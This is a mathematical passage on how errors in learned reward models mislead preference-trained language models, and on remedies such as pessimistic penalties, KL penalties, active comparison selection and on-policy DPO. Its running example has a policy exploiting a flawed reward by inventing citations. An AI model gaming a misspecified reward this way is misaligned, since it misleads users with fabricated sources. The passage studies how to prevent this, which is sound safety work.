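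The part with 1/N + ε is the approximation error. Increasing T doesn't reduce it, but more neurons or a better-aligned first stage can. Halving the sampling part takes 16 times as many samples. With a quadratic peak, halving β multiplies the approximation part by 3.4 and the sampling part by 2.6, even if the coverage factor stays the same. Offsetting the increase in the sampling part alone takes 45 times as many samples.

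These figures are for weights computed from the labels. Computing the weights from a frozen proxy reward is more practical but gives a worse bound. If the network's neurons and θ span k independent directions, the exponents of β become −1 − k/2 for the approximation part and −1 − k/4 for the sampling part. With k = 10, halving β multiplies the two parts by 64 and about 11. Adding neurons lowers 1/N but may increase k. These are upper bounds, and the authors note that the exponents can be smaller in magnitude when the proxy's peak has a favorable shape.

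A developer can't calculate these bounds for a real reward model, because ε depends on the unknown direction θ and human comparisons don't provide the numerical labels that the analysis assumes.

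## Reducing the error by penalties and new comparisons

When the policy's responses have much larger coverage widths than the compared pairs, a developer can penalize responses whose rewards the comparisons determine poorly, which takes no new labels. The developer can also collect new comparisons that reduce those widths.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues analyze a penalty of this kind under the name pessimistic maximum likelihood. It starts from the ordinary fitted weights ŵ and an error radius f, which bounds the regularized norm of the parameter error with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound for linear rewards supplies such an f. All weight vectors within f of ŵ form a confidence set, which contains the true weights with the same probability. For each policy π, the method computes a lower limit on the mean reward that this set allows, measured relative to the reference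 vector v:

V(π) = ŵᵀ(φ̄_π − v) − f · C_π.

It then returns the policy with the highest V. A greedy policy would maximize the first term alone.

Let J(π) = wᵀ(φ̄_π − v) be the true mean reward relative to the same baseline, π̂ the returned policy and π* any policy that we want to compare it with. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − V(π*)] + [V(π*) − V(π̂)] + [V(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes V. If the confidence set contains the true weights, V(π) is at most J(π) for every policy, so the last bracket is never positive either. The first bracket equals −Δᵀ(φ̄_π* − v) + f · C_π*, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its first part is at most f · C_π*. Hence

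J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · C_π*.

This is Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.2. They print it without the factor of 2, which the unspecified constant in f can absorb.

The returned policy's coefficient doesn't appear in the bound. In the earlier decomposition for a greedy policy, the last bracket was the amount by which the fit overrates the chosen responses, and the penalty removes that overestimate in advance. A poorly covered policy can still be chosen, but only if its lowest plausible reward is higher than every other policy's, in which case its true reward is at least that lowest plausible value.

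The proof does not require π* to be optimal, so the bound holds for every comparator at once. If v is the reference policy's mean feature vector, that policy's coefficient is zero, so the returned policy is at least as good as the reference policy whenever the confidence set contains the true weights.

In the four-response example, a confidence set must have a radius of at least 2.36/√n to contain the true weights after the misleading label. The width of a₁ is about √n, so its penalty is at least 2.36, which exceeds its fitted lead of 1.36 over a₄. The penalty on a₄ shrinks as 1/√n, so for large n the pessimistic policy picks a₄, the best response.

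C_π depends on the policy's average features, but ordinary training algorithms need a reward for each response, so a developer can instead subtract f times each response's width from its fitted reward. The same three brackets then give a bound with the comparator's average width in place of C_π*. The average width is never smaller than the width of the average features, so this bound on the mean reward is weaker. But the penalty also discourages responses whose errors would cancel in the mean.

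### The cost of caution

In the two-feature illustration, the fitted weights are (1.02, 1), and with λ at 0.010 the error radius is 0.42. Let v be the reference policy's mean feature vector. Answering one more question has a lowest plausible value of 1.02 − 0.42 = 0.60, so the pessimistic policy does it. Inventing one more citation has a width of 10 and a lowest plausible value of 1 − 4.2 = −3.2, so the policy avoids it. (If training can change both averages by small amounts, the policy still adds about 0.025 invented citations for each extra question answered, because the penalty on a joint change grows only with the square of a small second component.)

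Removing an invented citation has a lowest plausible value of −1 − 4.2 = −5.2, although its true value is +1. The pessimistic policy therefore keeps nearly all the citations that the reference policy invents. If the reference policy invents 0.5 per response, the pessimistic policy's reward is about 0.5 lower than that of a policy that invents none. Pessimism prevents the misleading label from making the policy worse, but it can't show whether adding or removing invented citations is better.

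The theoretical radius is usually far too large for a real network. In the earlier example with 4,096 features and 33,000 comparisons, the bound gave a radius of about 3.4, and a typical compared pair has a width of about 64. The penalty on such a pair would be about 218, although no gap in that example can exceed 2. Training with this penalty would hardly change the policy.

Developers therefore have to choose a smaller multiplier by experiment. Pace and colleagues note that the exact theoretical values can't be estimated and treat the multipliers as tuning parameters. With a smaller multiplier, the guarantee holds only if the true error is within the smaller radius.

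### Planning against the worst plausible reward

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to rewards without fixed features. Their confidence set contains every candidate reward whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a margin ζ of the best fit. For each policy, their method, FREEHAND, finds the candidate that gives the smallest improvement in mean reward over the reference policy. It then returns the policy with the largest worst-case improvement. Subtracting the reference policy's reward serves the same purpose as subtracting the reference vector for linear rewards.

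The proof uses the same three brackets. With the class-based coefficient C_class of a target policy, the shortfall is at most

C_class · κ · √(c · log(N(1/n)/δ) / n),

where κ, c and N are as in the earlier bound for general classes. Again only the target policy needs coverage. If the reference policy supplied one response in each compared pair, the returned policy is at least as good as that data source, apart from sampling error in estimating the reference policy's mean reward.

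A likelihood set can be tighter than the ellipsoid behind the width penalty. In the illustration, one label determines the weight on invented citations. Changing that weight from 1 to −1 lowers the log-likelihood by exactly 1, so any margin above 1 includes the true weight. The limit of 1.43 on the length of the weights rules out values much below −1. The worst reward for a policy that adds an invented citation is then about −1, which is close to the true value, compared with −3.2 under the width penalty. For a policy that removes invented citations, the worst-case weight is still +1, so this method doesn't remove them either.

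The difficulty is computation. Each change to the policy can change which reward is worst, and finding the worst reward among neural networks that fit the labels is itself a hard search. Zhan and colleagues describe the planning step as computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the confidence set with a term for the fit to the labels:

max over π, min over r′ of E_π[r′] − E_ref[r′] − b · ∑ᵢ log P(label i under r′).

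Training then alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. The reward update lowers the score of a response from the current policy, raises the score of a response from the reference policy, and improves the fit to a labeled pair. The policy update then raises the mean reward. This becomes ordinary training on the fitted reward when b is very large, but when b is very small, the reward update lowers the scores of whatever the policy writes, almost regardless of the labels.

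Alternating updates of two neural networks may also fail to reach the solution that the theorem assumes. Pace and colleagues point out that Zhan and colleagues did not validate their work experimentally. Pace and colleagues' own practical version trains several reward models on random resamples of the data and subtracts a multiple of the largest disagreement between them.

### What a KL penalty does instead

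Most developers already penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this penalty keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, and they offer their analysis as a rationale for it. In the earlier Gaussian model, this is right if both responses in every compared pair are independent draws from the reference policy. The squared width of the mean shift then equals the KL divergence, so the penalty discourages movement exactly where the data are sparse.

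If the data vary less than the reference policy along some direction, the two penalties differ. For a shift δ in the mean features, compare the objectives

ŵᵀδ − β · KL and ŵᵀδ − β · δᵀΣ_D⁻¹δ.

The best shift is Sŵ/β for the first and Σ_Dŵ/(2β) for the second, where S is the covariance of the reference policy's features. In the illustration, S has ½ for both features, while Σ_D has 0.9999 and 0.0001. At β = 1 the results are:

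| Penalty | Change in answered questions | Change in invented citations | Fitted improvement | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Squared width | 0.51 | 0.00005 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Raising β doesn't fix the first row, because it shrinks both shifts by the same factor. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't depend on whether 9,999 comparisons cover a direction or only one does.

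A KL penalty also does little to keep rare bad responses from becoming more common. If a policy raises the probability of one bad response from 0.0001 to 0.01 and scales down the others equally, the KL divergence is only 0.036. At β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.0036 from the penalized objective. If the fitted reward overrates that response by 2, the change can easily look worthwhile under the fitted reward but be harmful under the true one.

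The KL penalty still has practical advantages. It can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone, without the reward model's features, and it limits the damage from errors that those features can't represent. But it restrains useful changes as much as harmful ones.

### Which pairs to compare next

New comparisons can reduce the uncertainty that penalties only avoid. To see which pair reduces it most, let A = n(Σ_D + λI), and add a pair with feature difference x while keeping nλ fixed. The new matrix is A + xxᵀ, whose determinant is

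det(A + xxᵀ) = det(A) · (1 + h), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x.

Here h is the squared coverage width of x divided by n. For a fixed error limit, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det(A), so adding the new pair divides the volume by √(1 + h). The pair with the largest width therefore shrinks the ellipsoid most. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing this pair when a developer collects comparisons only to learn the reward.

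In the illustration, another pair that differs only in feature 1 has h = 1/9,999 and hardly changes the volume. A pair that differs by one invented citation has h = 1. Adding such pairs has the following effect:

| Added comparisons along feature 2 | Width of one invented citation | Standard error of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.07 |

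With 100 added comparisons, the fitted weight should be close to −1 and is very unlikely to have the wrong sign. Getting 100 such comparisons from the original source would require collecting about a million in total.

With fixed features, widths don't depend on the labels, so a developer can choose every pair by its width and still use the original bound, which requires only that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels. The developer can't rely on that bound when choosing pairs using the fitted reward or features trained on earlier labels, because both depend on the labels.

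However, width ignores the slope of the sigmoid. If a pair differs only by z invented citations, its true gap has size z, and its label contributes z²σ′(z) to the information about the weight. This contribution is 0.20 at z = 1 and peaks at 0.44 near z = 2.4. At z = 8, the width is 800, but the contribution is only 0.02 because labelers almost always agree on such a pair. A better rule multiplies the squared width by the estimated slope, but this makes the choice depend on earlier labels.

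The rule can also select pairs whose differences don't matter. Suppose a third feature counts Latin words, which hardly any compared response contains and no useful policy would write. Pairs that differ in this count then have very large widths, so the rule selects them first. A developer can avoid this by choosing pairs only from responses that a plausible policy would produce.

### Comparing the policy's own responses

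Kim and colleagues study the simplest way to do this: sample pairs from the current policy, label them, update the policy and repeat. They analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses β times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability as the reward. Their policies have the form

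π_θ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(θᵀφ(s, a)),

so θ corresponds to the reward weights divided by β.

Let C(r) be the largest covariance-ratio coefficient of the target policy relative to any policy within distance r of the target. If the current policy is at distance r from the target and the developer labels n pairs from the current policy, the squared distance after the update is at most of order C(r)/n. A smaller distance means a smaller C(r), so each successful round makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

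As an invented example, suppose that C(r) equals e^(2r), the upper limit that Kim and colleagues prove, that the starting distance is 3, and that every other constant is 1. C(3) is then about 403. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the distance falls from 3 to 0.64 after the first round, 0.060 after the second, and 0.034 after the third. Labeling all 3,000 pairs from the starting policy would leave a distance of 0.37, and reaching 0.034 that way would take about 358,000 comparisons.

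#### Fixed data against repeated rounds

Let R be the limit on the length of θ and write C for C(R). For a target error ε in θ, Kim and colleagues prove that methods restricted to the starting policy's responses need on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Their introduction gives a total on the order of C · log(1/ε) comparisons for on-policy training, where the logarithm comes from the number of rounds. The full result shows a smaller reduction, because on-policy training needs the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε), up to further logarithms. The table uses R = 10 and C = 10,000 and sets all constants to 1.

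| Target error ε | Fixed data: C/ε² | On-policy: R²/ε² | On-policy: C · log(R/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 1 million | 69,000 |

On-policy rounds reduce the number of comparisons needed for a precise target by a factor of about C/R², which is 100 here, but they don't reduce it for a rough target. Both approaches need at least on the order of C comparisons to begin. If the starting policy almost never writes an informative response, its first batch won't contain one.

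The theorem therefore requires each batch to exceed a threshold proportional to C. The threshold's other factors include 52 and the number of features divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the target policy's covariance. With 4,096 features and feature vectors of length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 1/4,096, so these factors multiply to at least about 870 million. The theorem explains why repeated rounds can help, but developers can't use it to decide how large to make them.

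If C(r) grows fast enough with distance, using large first and last batches with smaller ones between them should reach the same error with fewer comparisons. The first batch needs to be large to overcome poor coverage, and the last because it determines the final precision.

#### When a policy's responses become too similar

Sampling both responses from the policy can fail when training has gone too far. In the earlier example, a policy chose between a response and the same response with one more invented citation. At β = 0.25 it picked the extra citation 98 percent of the time. Two draws from this policy differ in citations 3.5 percent of the time, so 1,000 new pairs contain about 35 useful ones. At β = 0.1 the policy picks the extra citation almost every time, and two draws differ only once in 11,000 pairs, so comparing its own responses provides almost no evidence that the extra citation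 is bad.

Pairing each policy response with a reference response solves this problem, because the reference policy adds the citation only half the time, so about half the pairs differ in whether they include it. A moderate KL penalty also helps by preserving variation in the policy's responses.

### A design that needs only two rounds

Kim and colleagues also propose mixing the policy's responses with a fixed set of deliberately varied ones. They build on G-optimal design, which chooses how often to sample each candidate to minimize the largest width over all candidates. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the square of this minimum is d, the number of features.

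In the illustration, if each pair differs by 1 in a single feature, the best design splits the comparisons equally between the two features. With 5,000 comparisons for each feature, both widths are √2 and both weights have a standard error of about 0.03. The original 10,000 comparisons gave widths of 1 and 100.

Comparisons pair responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues construct the design in two steps. For each prompt, they first find the distribution of responses that minimizes the largest width around the distribution's mean. They then choose how often to use each prompt. The largest squared width is at most d². They leave open whether a better choice of prompts could reduce this to order d.

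Half of each batch comes from this design and half from the current policy. After the first round, the design's comparisons limit the error in every direction, so the updated policy covers the target policy well. In the second round, the updated policy's own responses reduce the error where it matters for the target policy. The total number of comparisons is of order dR²/ε², up to logarithms, and doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. The result assumes bounded true rewards and an ε of order 1/d or smaller.

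A language model has too many possible responses to list, and the construction requires a separate design for every prompt. A developer could apply it to a pool of sampled responses, but the guarantee would cover only the responses in that pool. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test the design.

### Experiments with repeated rounds

Those experiments compare ordinary DPO with its on-policy version. In the first, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to summarize posts from TL;DR, using labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO trained on five rounds of new responses, while ordinary DPO made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version gained much more in reward and in win rate against the starting model, as judged by gpt-5-mini. Ordinary DPO leveled off early and then got worse.

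The second experiment started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and used prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from another 8-billion-parameter reward model. It measured performance on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.97 |
| Off-policy DPO, three passes | 41.26 |
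| On-policy DPO, first round | 39.83 |
| On-policy DPO, second round | 43.16 |
| On-policy DPO, third round | 45.44 |

The pattern fits the theory, but on-policy training also received new labels in every round. The experiments match the amount of training but not the number of labels, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Kim and colleagues also didn't report the coverage coefficient at each round, which would have tested the proposed mechanism directly. Since reward models supplied the labels, the policies may also have learned those models' errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of policies trained directly on a reward model's scores, the reward model's error remains no matter how many responses it scores.

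Repeated rounds can also weaken a KL penalty. In each round, REBEL, which fits a policy to differences in reward scores, measures divergence from the previous round's policy. If every round reaches its optimum, K rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(K · r/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by K. In the same chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.81 in the third round and fell to 42.90 by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.07. These differences are small but agree with the calculation. Measuring divergence from the original reference policy avoids this weakening.

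### Selecting comparisons by disagreement

When a reward has no fixed features, a developer can select pairs on which several plausible reward models disagree. For a linear reward, this is the same as selecting by width, because the largest difference between the gaps that two weight vectors in the ellipsoid around ŵ assign to a pair is 2f times the pair's width.

Pace and colleagues tested selection by disagreement on control tasks where the learner couldn't interact with the real environment. The first method, the baseline, picked pairs of recorded action sequences at random. The second picked the recorded pair with the most disagreement about which sequence a labeler would prefer. The third trained policies that were optimal under different plausible rewards, simulated their behavior, and compared the simulated sequences with the most disagreement. The table gives the mean number of comparisons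 each method needed, over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale.

| Task | Random pairs | Largest disagreement | Simulated behavior of candidate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a small artificial problem | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| MiniGrid-FourRooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah-Random, a simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 |

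Selection by disagreement saved 34 to 42 percent of the comparisons in three of the four tasks, but almost none in Star MDP. The Star MDP result is consistent with Pace and colleagues' theory, in which the bound for disagreement is never worse than the bound for random selection but can equal it. Comparing candidate policies did better in every task. On a simulator of sepsis treatment, it needed 225 comparisons, while disagreement alone needed 642.

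Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this difference in *OPRIDE*. Disagreement about the reward can be largest in situations that no good policy reaches, so labels there improve the reward model without improving the policy. Yang and colleagues instead train several value functions, which estimate total future reward, and select the two recorded sequences whose difference in value these functions disagree about most. They report strong results with as few as ten comparisons on robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

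These tasks involve far simpler behavior than writing text, so the savings may not carry over to language models. Pace and colleagues also had to learn a simulator before they could compare candidate policies, and errors in the simulator increased the number of comparisons needed. Language models avoid this step, though, because they can produce the candidate responses directly.

Their method also combines optimism with pessimism. It collects comparisons on behavior that might be optimal under some plausible reward, but chooses the final policy using a cautious estimate. A developer can do the same by training several policies on different plausible rewards, labeling pairs of their responses, and applying a width or disagreement penalty only when training the policy that will be released.

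### Choosing between penalties and labels

| Remedy | New labels | Main requirement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width penalty | None | Features that represent what labelers value, and a suitable multiplier | Leaves faults of the reference policy in place |
| Worst reward in a likelihood set | None | A reward class that contains the true reward | The search misses the worst reward |
| KL penalty | None | A reference policy similar to the data source | Allows movement in directions that the data hardly cover |
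| Widest pairs | Few, if the candidates are relevant | The same features as the width penalty | Labels go to differences that no useful policy produces |
| Comparisons of the policy's responses | A new batch in each round | A starting policy that sometimes writes informative responses | The responses become too similar to compare |

Added comparisons also shrink the penalty, and a stricter penalty requires more of them. After 100 added comparisons in the illustration, the fitted weight on invented citations is about −1, with a standard error of 0.22. A penalty of two standard errors, or 0.45 per citation, leaves a lowest plausible gain of 0.55 for removing one, so the pessimistic policy now removes them. The proven theoretical radius with λ = 0 still gives a penalty of 2.3 per citation, which blocks the change. Overcoming that penalty would take about 530 added comparisons, more than five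 times as many.

If the network doesn't represent the relevant property, neither the width penalty nor selection by width can find the error. Suppose again that the network counts citations without representing whether they are real. Responses with invented citations have small widths, so the penalty hardly affects them and the selection rule doesn't choose them. Human labels on the policy's own responses would reveal the error, because labelers would reject responses that the fitted reward ranks highly. Refitting only the final layer would then lower the weight on all citations, including real ones. The developer has to retrain the network on the new comparisons to separate real citations from invented ones, and then recompute the covariance.
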